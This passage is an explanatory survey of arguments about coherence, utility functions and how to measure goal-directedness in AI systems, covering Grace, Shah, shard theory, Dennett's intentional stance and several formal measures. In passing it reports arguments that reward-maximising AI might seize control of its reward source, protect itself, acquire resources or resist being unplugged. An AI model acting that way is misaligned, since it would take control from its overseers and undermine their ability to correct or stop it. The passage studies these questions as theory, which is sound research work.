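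Bales doesn't put numbers on these drawbacks and benefits, so his conclusion that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits is a judgement. But his fallback position seems well supported. It is that competition and development will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, mainly in situations that they often meet and where losses are likely. How useful this is for prediction depends on what we can say about the utility function.

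### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, starts from a similar position and argues that even a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour matters. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued that coherence tells us nothing about what an agent will do, because every behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that even if an outsider can find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, the agent may still be incoherent by the standard of its own preferences, and may change as a result.

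In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually has separate internal preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to reform.

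Grace describes three ways such waste could make agents more coherent. An agent might revise its own preferences, its designers might revise them, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the revised agent to resemble the old one, with fewer conflicts among its preferences. For example, an agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of purchases. She thinks coherence generally makes agents more goal-directed, because an agent that no longer works against itself will pursue its aims more effectively.

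This reasoning requires the agent to have preferences in some internal sense, apart from its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to drive off when the argument ends. The comparison is persuasive for people, but applying it to a machine would require finding the parts that correspond to the two sides of the argument. Her reply to Shah therefore relies on evidence about mechanism as well as behaviour.

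AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) doesn't claim that the pressure on agents to become coherent is strong. It lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its preferences. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and still make the inconsistent choices Allais described.

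*Consequentialists*, which defends Yudkowsky's view, argues that the main benefit of coherence is ordinary efficiency. An animal with one reflex to put food in its mouth and another to spit out whatever is in its mouth will starve even if no one exploits it. This argument avoids Bales's objection that exploiters are rare. But it supports a more limited conclusion, because evolution will remove the conflicts that make an animal lose many meals and may never remove the others.

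### Values that depend on context

Some alignment researchers do not think that this pressure leads to *strong coherence*, which they define as deciding, at least approximately, by maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. They argue that strong coherence is unnatural for any intelligent system that a search process produces, whether the process is natural selection or the gradient descent that trains neural networks, and nobody knows how to write a highly intelligent system by hand instead.

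Their account comes from *shard theory*, which holds that a learning system acquires many separate habits of decision, or shards, because each one led to reward in some type of situation. A shard becomes more active in situations like those that formed it. This resembles Tooby and Cosmides's description of organisms as adaptation-executers. They add that a system with such values would not choose to become a maximiser of one fixed function, because it would lose most of what it now cares about. A person who values friendship, music and a clear conscience in different circumstances would have good reason to refuse a pill that replaced these values with a single goal.

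One critic replied that coherence should spread inside such a system, because if a few shards happen to cooperate, they will achieve more than shards that keep undoing each other's work, and will come to dominate. The view's proponent answered that different shards are strongest in different situations, so there is no fixed coalition to take over.

A survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein seems to support the shard theorists. He asked experts to rate the intelligence and coherence of various entities, and they tended to rate the more intelligent ones as less coherent. They rated a single ant among the most coherent and humans among the least. But the respondents may have been rating how simple an entity's behaviour looks. An ant that follows a few fixed routines can seem single-minded, even if it would abandon its supposed goal as soon as somebody moved it somewhere unfamiliar.

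The shard theorists have a good case against a single fixed utility function over states, but a weaker one against coherence in general. A mouse that looks for food when hungry and hides when a hawk is overhead has values that depend on context, but it doesn't waste anything as a result. Its choices are inconsistent only if it keeps reversing them at a loss while its circumstances stay the same. The argument about the pill also doesn't apply to small repairs, since the creature that settles on twelve blue balls per red one keeps nearly everything it valued. An observer can even represent the mouse with a utility function, as with Nadia, by including its hunger and the hawk in the description of each outcome.

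## The objection that every behaviour fits some utility function

An observer can attribute a utility function to the mouse by including hunger and hawks in the outcomes. If the observer adds enough detail to make each outcome a complete history, some utility function fits any behaviour, even that of a thermostat or a stopped clock, and the same method constructs it every time.

### The recipe

1. Write down the system's policy, which covers what it would do after every possible sequence of inputs.
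2. Take each possible history and check whether the system's actions in it follow that policy at every step.
3. Assign 1 to the history if they do and 0 if they don't.

The system always scores 1, and no policy can score more, so the system maximises the function.

Suppose the thermostat takes three readings, of 18, 20 and 22 degrees. It switches the heater on at 18, leaves it on at 20 and switches it off at 22. The recipe assigns 1 to "on, on, off" and 0 to the other seven possible output sequences. If the readings are 22, 20 and 18 instead, it assigns 1 to "off, off, on". The thermostat is therefore a perfect maximiser. But a thermostat wired backwards, which heats warm rooms and not cold ones, is also a perfect maximiser, because its function assigns 1 to "off, off, on" when the readings are 18, 20 and 22.

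Some versions of the recipe award a point for each step that follows the policy, and these need a correction. Suppose the thermostat earns a point for every minute it follows its policy. If it always follows the policy, it burns out after 100 minutes with 100 points. If it departs from the policy for one particular minute, it runs for 1,000 minutes and earns 999 points, so a maximiser would depart. The function fits the thermostat's behaviour again if the thermostat can earn nothing after its first departure, because departing then earns at most 99 points.

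### From Dewey's proof to Tyler's wrapper

An early version of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proves that any agent can be rewritten as one that maximises its own utility function. The paper compares highly intelligent agents that maximise a reward from outside with ones that apply their own utility function to what they observe. Dewey argued that reward maximisers tend to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. He would have liked to find a similar tendency among agents with their own utility functions, but there could be none, because the proof implies that such agents can behave in any way.

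The writer Tim Tyler had published much the same argument, but as a point in favour of utility functions. His version wraps a utility maximiser around any existing model of a system. The wrapper feeds inputs to the model, assigns a utility of 1 to the action the model selects and 0 to all others, and then performs the action with the highest utility. Tyler used this to answer people who claimed that a human utility function must be extremely complex. The wrapped model is only slightly more complex than the model inside it. He also thought that a common format would help people compare agents of different designs, much as the Turing machine provides a common format for computers.

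A critic on the forum LessWrong called the result a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The model chooses the action before the wrapper assigns it a 1, so removing the scoring would change nothing. Tyler answered that without the scoring the system wouldn't be a utility maximiser, and that the proof was meant to show that a utility maximiser can copy any agent. He was right about the proof, but the wrapper helps little in comparing agents. Every wrapped agent prefers whatever its model picks, so finding out how two of them differ requires comparing their models.

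### The thermostat dispute

Tyler had already defended utility functions in a discussion prompted by the forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). His first example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose goal he took to be clean floors. His opponent replied that clean floors were the designers' goal, which was separate from any purposes of the machine's own. In case the Roomba was too complicated an example, he also asked what the utility function of a room thermostat was.

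Tyler said that the framework handled thermostats too. The function would rank the device's possible outputs given the temperature it sensed. It would be fairly simple in a thermostat that uses a metal strip, because the strip bends in proportion to the temperature. His opponent asked exactly what this function was, and said he could see only the trivial one that gives 1 to whatever the device does. Tyler replied that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology but is still useful, and that separating an agent's utility function from its beliefs shows which part of the agent is fixed. After more requests to see the function, Tyler called the discussion tedious and left, and his opponent compared the missing functions to invisible dragons.

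Tyler could have proposed the function that subtracts half a point per click. That function at least makes a prediction about other rooms, although a wrong one. The function from the recipe is never wrong, but only because whoever writes it down must already know what the thermostat will do in each room.

A third participant explained why it is still useful to know people's motives. A person can do an enormous number of things, and learning that she wants to catch a flight rules out most of them. A thermostat can do only two things, so learning its goal saves little work.

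In another exchange below the post, a defender of utility functions granted that nobody would find one by cutting open an animal. The aim, the defender said, was to build a model that behaves like the animal and learn from the model's utility function. But behaviour may not determine what that function contains. Suppose somebody pokes a dog with a hot poker whenever it barks, and it barks less. One participant said the dog now values barking less. The defender said its values had not changed, because it had always disliked pain and had only come to believe that barking causes it. A critic suggested that the connections leading to the neuron for barking had weakened, which fits either description.

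### Shah's argument about goals

In 2018 Rohin Shah used the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which Grace acknowledges others had already observed, against the argument that a highly intelligent AI must maximise expected utility and is therefore dangerous. Shah argued that showing that an AI maximises some utility function is not enough to show that it is dangerous. His examples included a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A". Both perfectly maximise some utility function, but they don't appear to be pursuing a goal. They also can't be money-pumped in any meaningful sense, because they don't seem to prefer anything.

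One reader objected that the twitching robot might be dangerous after all, because a broken robot can't twitch and so it might gather resources to keep itself working. This would be true of a robot that maximised its twitching, but Shah had in mind a random number generator connected to some motors. If this robot breaks down after a week, it does nothing about it, so the function that fits it must assign 1 to a history in which it twitches for a week and then lies still. During that week, a function that awards a point per twitch might have fitted just as well. The two functions imply different behaviour when somebody reaches for the plug, but observing the twitching doesn't show which one is right.

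Shah made a similar point about errors in an AI's utility function. If the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error might consist of assigning 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. Many people fear that a slight error in a powerful AI's utility function would cause a catastrophe. That fear makes sense for errors about a broad goal that the AI pursues, such as an error about whether people care that their experiences are real. Omohundro's predictions that AI systems will protect themselves and acquire resources also assume that the systems have goals.

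Shah still thought that people were likely to build goal-directed agents. He also thought that an AI with an explicit utility function inside it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He denied only that the mathematics of expected utility establishes that AI systems will be goal-directed without evidence about what people will build.

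The axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem restrict preferences among lotteries, and the choices Allais described violate them. But someone who watches a single history never sees the agent choose between lotteries. AI Impacts accepts a version of Shah's point: whatever an agent has done, it may have ranked the resulting history above every other.

### A theorem about goals and beliefs

McGregor, timorl and Virgo make the objection more precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) and prove their results in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). The intentional stance is Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. McGregor and colleagues ask which systems an observer can treat this way if the observer knows exactly how each would respond to any inputs.

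The observer invents an environment, which represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings, and specifies an event in it that counts as success. The system's supposed goal is to make that event happen at least once. If no policy would have a better chance of success in the invented environment than the system's own, the observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system, whatever its actual surroundings are.

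Every system has at least one such reading. For example, the observer can invent an environment in which success is impossible, so all policies are equally good. This reading is uninformative because it fits every system. A stricter test requires the system's policy to be the single best one. McGregor and colleagues show that a system passes this test for some invented environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same outputs.

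A simple example shows why a thermostat passes. An environment supplies temperature readings at random, and each minute that a device responds as the thermostat's policy prescribes, a hidden bell rings with probability 1/2. After the first wrong response, the bell never rings again. The device succeeds if the bell rings at least once, so the thermostat is certain to succeed eventually. A device that first departs from the policy in the third minute gets only two chances, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. A device that departs from it only after some rare sequence of readings is also slightly less likely to succeed than the thermostat, because that sequence might come up. The thermostat's policy is therefore the only optimal one.

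A random system can't pass, because its policy may tie for best but can't be the only best one. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to twitch left or right. If twitching left succeeds 60% of the time and twitching right succeeds 80% of the time, tossing the coin succeeds 70% of the time, and always twitching right would be better. If both succeed 70% of the time, tossing the coin also succeeds 70% of the time, but so does always twitching left.

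McGregor and colleagues describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it rules out a natural way to detect agents, which is to look for behaviour that only agents show. A switch stuck in one position passes the strict test, and a poker player who bluffs at random fails it. The theorem challenges the method that Orseau and colleagues tried on objects moving among balloons, but doesn't refute it, because they allowed only four goals, whereas the theorem applies when the observer can invent any goal and any environment.

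Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time wouldn't help much. If a reading fits a system now, an updated version will fit it after any further inputs and outputs. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and also assumes that success has not yet happened. This assumption is harmless because a system that wants at least one success has nothing left to gain after the first.

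The classical expected utility theorems leave much less freedom than McGregor and colleagues' framework. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function is unique up to scale and shift, whereas entirely different environments can single out the same policy. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank these interpretations. They suspect that it will rarely be fruitful to explain a real agent by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does or fail.

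They think that limits on an agent's abilities may provide a better standard. In a simple version of the *absent-minded driver* problem, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he turns off at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. For a driver without memory, this random policy is the only optimal one. A goal can thus single out random behaviour, but only if the observer knows what the driver can't remember.

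### Restricting the outcomes

The recipe works because it can treat any two histories as different outcomes. One reply to Shah proposes grouping histories together unless the difference might matter to something that shapes agents, such as evolution or an AI developer. Nobody is likely to care whether a robot twitches left-right-left or right-left-right, so both histories would count as the same outcome. No utility function could then rank the robot's actual sequence of twitches above the alternatives.

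This restores content if the observer knows which differences could matter. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can state such a restriction in general. In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks like a waste of $150 if utility depends only on where the traveller is, but if it depends on the whole journey, the traveller may have wanted a round trip.

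A utility function over states would also leave out reasonable preferences, such as caring about keeping a promise. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not be enough to determine whether she has succeeded, because records disappear and people can forge them. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

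Ngo points out that even a utility function over states can fit any behaviour, including the robot's twitches, if it rates all states equally. One commenter replied that such ties are vanishingly rare among possible reward functions, so an observer could reasonably exclude them. But strange beliefs can make behaviour fit a utility function just as strange preferences can. The traveller going in circles, for example, may think that each return to San Francisco brings a chance of a large prize.

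The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are a little older each time. Similarly, we would usually call someone inconsistent if they refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, but accepting the second offer leads to a different state from accepting the first, because the person now remembers refusing. Observers ignore such differences because they seem unimportant, but the axioms of expected utility don't require an agent to ignore them.

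Ngo concludes that a claim about coherent behaviour has content only after someone has excluded excessive indifference, unreasonable beliefs and unimportant details. Since the theorems define none of these, he would stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which he accepts is partly subjective. This seems too pessimistic about particular cases. For example, someone who attributes a temperature goal to a thermostat can leave the device's age out of the description of outcomes without much controversy. Ngo's objection is stronger against arguments about all intelligent agents, because nobody yet knows which details those agents will care about.

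### Asking what the system would have done

Another response to Shah is that a single history is too little evidence. One reviewer wrote that his argument works less well when we specify what a system would do in other circumstances, which people can often do in practice. Shah agreed that attributing a utility function is no longer empty in that case, but asked how anyone could learn what a future AI would do in other circumstances merely from the assumption that it is intelligent.

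Shah conceded more than he needed to, because his version of the recipe starts with the whole policy. The thermostat's function already assigns a 1 for every possible sequence of readings, and McGregor and colleagues also assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any input. Knowing the counterfactual behaviour therefore adds nothing as long as the domain is unrestricted.

Attributing a utility function becomes powerful when the observer limits in advance what the function can depend on. If an observer claims that the thermostat's utility depends only on room temperature, the fact that it runs Levine's air conditioner in a cold room is evidence against the claim. The same behaviour isn't evidence against the function from the recipe, which assigns it a 1 too.

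The reviewer's example was a bacterium swimming in search of food. Its energy is limited, so if food is what matters to it, coherence constrains how it should spend that energy. Biologists could test these predictions and might find them wrong. Shah accepted that it is often easy to see what counts as a resource in a concrete case like this. The predictions then come from knowledge about bacteria as much as from the theorem.

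### Penalising complexity

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but proposed a different test, under which a system is goal-directed if modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of each possible movement, and select the one that the robot's utility function rates highest. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed by this test.

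Fernandez distinguished making a system easier to predict from making the predictive program shorter. Someone with a chess program's source code could calculate its next move by hand, but in most situations would do better to ask which move would help it win. How much effort this saves depends on the observer's abilities. The length of the shortest predictive program depends on the programming language. Changing the language can alter a comparison of lengths by only a limited amount, but that might be enough to reverse the verdict for systems as simple as a twitching robot or a thermostat.

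Shah replied that a standard based on the observer's convenience can't support an argument that AI is dangerous. People without technical knowledge may best predict what their laptops will do by treating them as if they had goals, but they needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. One answer was that a definition of agency should include mice, even though they aren't dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser in the best available model. This weakens the laptop example, but the observer's ignorance still affects which model is best.

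Another critic appealed to physical limits on complexity. A system that followed an arbitrary policy over histories might need to store a separate response for every possible sequence of inputs, and nobody could build a large enough memory. Shah answered that the randomly twitching robot would be easy to build. Physical limits therefore exclude most policies, but not all the aimless ones.

### What training selects for

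Yudkowsky answered Shah by considering how agents are formed. Engineers train a reinforcement learning system by rewarding some results more than others. If they reward what happens later in an episode, a system that keeps making circular trades, as the collector did, will do badly. Natural selection similarly disfavours animals that run in circles. Somebody could still invent a utility function that values the circular trades, but such training would not favour a system that had it.

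This reply is substantial because it gives a reason to expect some utility functions and not others. One of Shah's defenders pointed out that it holds only if developers train AI systems in a way that makes them care about future outcomes, and if such systems then become more coherent as they become more capable. Coherence theorems concern only the second condition. The defender accepted that some current training already rewards successful outcomes, but thought it far from certain that AI systems would end up caring about almost nothing else.

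He illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a school. If the pupils don't care about making pretend money and would rather make the share prices display their favourite silly numbers, they will pass up many easy profits. An opponent replied that these pupils would soon run out of money and that traders with a coherent strategy would come to dominate. This reply fits a market where money determines who can keep trading. It is less clear that it applies to an AI, because developers decide whether to keep running it and may prefer a system that follows instructions to one that pursues results by any available means.

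Levine's warning that a trained system may not pursue its reward applies here. If developers reward an AI for producing correct accounts, it might come to care about correct figures, or it might only learn a habit of following the bookkeeping steps that usually led to reward. If those steps began to produce wrong figures, only an AI that cared about correct figures would have a reason to stop following them.

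## The view that a utility function is justified when it predicts

To tell whether that bookkeeping AI has a goal or only a habit, an observer could ask which description better predicts its behaviour. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal to the extent that expecting it to pursue that goal predicts what it does.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways for a chess player to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the *physical stance*, she traces the electricity through its circuits. From the *design stance*, she works through its program and assumes the machine runs it without faults. From the *intentional stance*, she asks what the best move would be for an opponent that knows the position and wants to win. The first two would work in principle, but the best chess computers were already too complex for even their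 designers to predict in these ways.

The intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour from what it ought to believe and want, given its situation. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, without knowing anything about its training or its brain. The stance is useful even when it doesn't pick out a single action. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so an observer who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can ignore the rest. This tells the observer something new, whereas attributing to a lectern a desire to stay put does not.

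The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict people particle by particle, and would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. People might then have beliefs and desires only relative to observers who are worse at physics. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but would miss that he, or any other broker, could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not anybody uses it. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

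How well the intentional stance works is a matter of degree. A bare thermostat's control mechanism could just as easily run a water tank, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett imagines adding a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit the device, and it becomes more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the room, but there is no point at which it suddenly acquires real ones. The stance also works imperfectly on people. When someone deceives himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes.

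The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a minimum condition for attributing desires, which thermostats don't meet. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Saying that it wants food shows what these cases have in common, which a physiologist's account is unlikely to do. One mechanical rule already covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants warmth wouldn't unify anything further. Bennett's condition seems right as a minimum, but systems that meet it can still differ in how varied their behaviour is. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum summary of Dennett's ideas for people working on AI safety, recommends that they treat agency as a matter of degree instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents".

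### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this degree into a probability by comparing two classes of description. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a utility function together with some tendency to make mistakes in pursuing it. Every description starts with a weight, which in the general theory halves with each extra bit needed to write the description down. A description ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

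The observer then works out how probable each description makes the observed behaviour, and takes the weighted average within each class. If A is the average for agents and D the average for devices, and the observer starts with even odds, then

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

In the grid with four balloons, the devices could respond only to their last move and to what lay in front of them. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were about 280 trillion possible fixed rules for the devices, whereas the agents had only four possible goals. When an object went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of its path was about 1 in 82,000 under the agent class and about 1 in 77 million under the device class. The odds that the object was an agent were therefore about 940 to 1.

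| What the object did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it was stronger evidence of a goal than the straight route. This is because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and an object without a goal would probably not have reached it.

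For random movement, the odds of 12 to 1 show only that the device class predicted the path less badly than the agent class, because the formula compares only those two classes. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one in four would have predicted the path better than either class did.

The method's verdict also depends on which goals are considered and whether agents may change them. One object walked until it met a wall and then turned right, and the method classed it as a device. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals considered, so the experiment never tested whether the object was an agent with that goal. Another object headed for one balloon and then turned away to a different one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one that this object was a device. If agents may occasionally change goals, the same path gives odds of about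 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. Allowing such changes is reasonable, since psychologists have found that people do switch goals in this way. Because switches have to be rare, the allowance doesn't let an observer explain every path.

Another difficulty for the general theory is that anyone can turn a description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a program that works out the best actions for a given utility function. If this program takes 20 bits, the device description is at most 20 bits longer than the agent description, so the odds in favour of an agent can never rise much above a million to one. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions for computing time as well as length, which increases the penalty on the translated description.

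### How goal-directed is a mouse that usually finds the cheese?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as the baseline for prediction, instead of a class of devices. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function with some degree of competence than by treating all its available actions as equally likely.

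The measure needs a model of incompetent pursuit, because an observer who expected only perfect choices would be refuted by the first mistake. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. "As random as possible" means having the highest entropy, and it keeps the observer from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single choice, these noisy-optimal policies all have the form

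chance of action a = e^(βU(a)) / (the sum of e^(βU) over all available actions)

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and β measures how reliably the system pursues it. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more and more certain. In a longer task, U(a) also has to include the value of the later choices that an action leads to, which the system will again make noisily.

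To score a system, the observer finds the β that predicts its behaviour best:

score = average of ln(predicted chance of the action it takes) − ln(1/n)

Here n is the number of available actions, and for a task with several decisions the observer adds up their scores.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can see which end, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The predicted chance of going to the cheese is

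e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

which equals 0.8 when e^(2β) is 4, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The calculation is then:

- with the noisy-optimal policy, 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- with random guessing, ln 0.5 = −0.69
- score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

No other β gives a higher score. A predicted chance of 70% would score 0.17, and 90% would score 0.15. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is a chance of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, this mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

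The scores measure the evidence that a mouse is seeking the cheese rather than choosing at random. If the first mouse reaches the cheese in eight runs out of ten, a noisy cheese-seeker would be about 7 times as likely to make those choices as a mouse that tosses a coin. If the second mouse reaches it in all ten, a perfect cheese-seeker would be 1,024 times as likely to make those choices as the coin-tosser.

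### Units and aversions

Doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so it shouldn't change the score. The score stays the same because the best β halves, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The simpler method of fixing β at 1 lacks this advantage. With β fixed, doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 raises the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed merely because the units had changed.

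The noisy-optimal policies also allow negative values of β, which describe systems that do worse than chance. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs to it, and it also scores 0.69. This seems wrong for a measure of how far the mouse is pursuing cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues defend it because the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. Similarly, a pupil who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers. They add that anyone who prefers to distinguish seekers from avoiders can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

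### When nobody knows the utility function

An observer may suspect that a system is pursuing something without knowing what. For example, they may suspect that a content recommender is changing its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose the variables that the system might care about, consider every utility function over them, and take the highest score. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three functions to try, apart from differences of scale and shift. The mouse could prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it, or be indifferent.

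The score depends on which variables the utility function is defined over. If they include the system's own actions, the recipe for post hoc utility functions gives every deterministic policy the highest possible score, which is consistent with McGregor and colleagues' theorem that every system can be interpreted as having some goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, because producing text is the model's action.

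Even a sensible variable may not be what the system ultimately wants. Suppose the mouse has to fetch a token, and a machine exchanges the token for cheese nine times out of ten, whatever else the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the mouse must score at least as high for the token as for the cheese. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal in an earlier step towards it. It also means that a high score for the token doesn't show that the mouse wants tokens for their own sake.

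### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to cross the grid while avoiding a cliff along the top edge, and wind sometimes pushes the agent one square towards it. In the first experiment, the policies made random moves between 10% and 90% of the time. The score fell towards zero as the moves became more random, both for the true reward function and for the best function a search could find.

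Nevertheless, with 10% random moves, the policy scored only 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function found. This is probably because a noisy-optimal policy makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while these policies made random moves as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a low score may mean that the system has a different goal or makes a different kind of mistake.

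In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Best score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal got easier, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when more policies can achieve it. The best score stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. The search evidently missed a better function in the top row, since the true reward scored higher than anything it found. MacDermott and colleagues note that their search can stop too early and guarantees only a lower bound.

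The bottom row is a problem for inferring a system's goal from the highest score. The policy was optimal for a goal of four squares, yet a narrower goal predicted it much better. The difference would matter if somebody blocked the nearest squares, because only an agent with the wider goal would have a reason to go to the others.

The measure also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the grid. Computing a score requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough, and large environments may require too much computation.

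### Ability and effort

A mouse can miss the cheese because it isn't trying or because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, confuse the two. They propose comparing a system with the best it could do given its abilities:

score = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result)

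Suppose a second mouse can't see the cheese and always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Random choices would average 0, and 0.6 is the most this mouse could average, so it scores 1. The earlier mouse, which could see the cheese, also averages 0.6, but it could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in 2025 on language models that had to build towers from blocks. The models could measure a block's height as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly off. Most models did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements, although they had estimated heights reasonably well when that was their whole task. The approach requires deciding which abilities a task needs and testing them separately, which is easier for stacking blocks than for most real work.

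The mouse with the poor nose is also a problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. An observer who compares its choices with the position of the cheese scores it 0.19, the same as the mouse that sees. An observer who compares them with what it smells can predict every choice and scores it 0.69. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by judging an agent's actions against both the facts and the agent's internal representations.

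### Empty mazes and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard begin their criticism by removing the cheese from the maze. Every route is then an equally good way of getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from the best possible search. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score available there, so it doesn't show that a mouse has no interest in cheese.

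The objection is right, although a measure of evidence should probably give 0 where there is no evidence. It is more serious for a mouse that searches every corner because somebody has just removed the cheese. Dennett would say that the mouse wants cheese and falsely believes that some is there. To get the same result from the measure, an observer would have to score the mouse in the maze it expects instead of the one it is in.

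Rajcic and Søgaard's next objection extends their question of whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. The mouse might also refuse mozzarella, or want cheese only with olives. They argue that there is no general way to tell whether a system's goal has a certain list of conditions or one more. An experimenter can distinguish any two particular goals, for instance by offering mozzarella, but there will always be further conditions to test. This often doesn't matter for prediction, since goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation the observer will meet are equally useful for predicting it. It can matter in cases like CliffWorld, where the narrow and wide goals fitted the same policy but would lead to different behaviour as soon as the grid changed.

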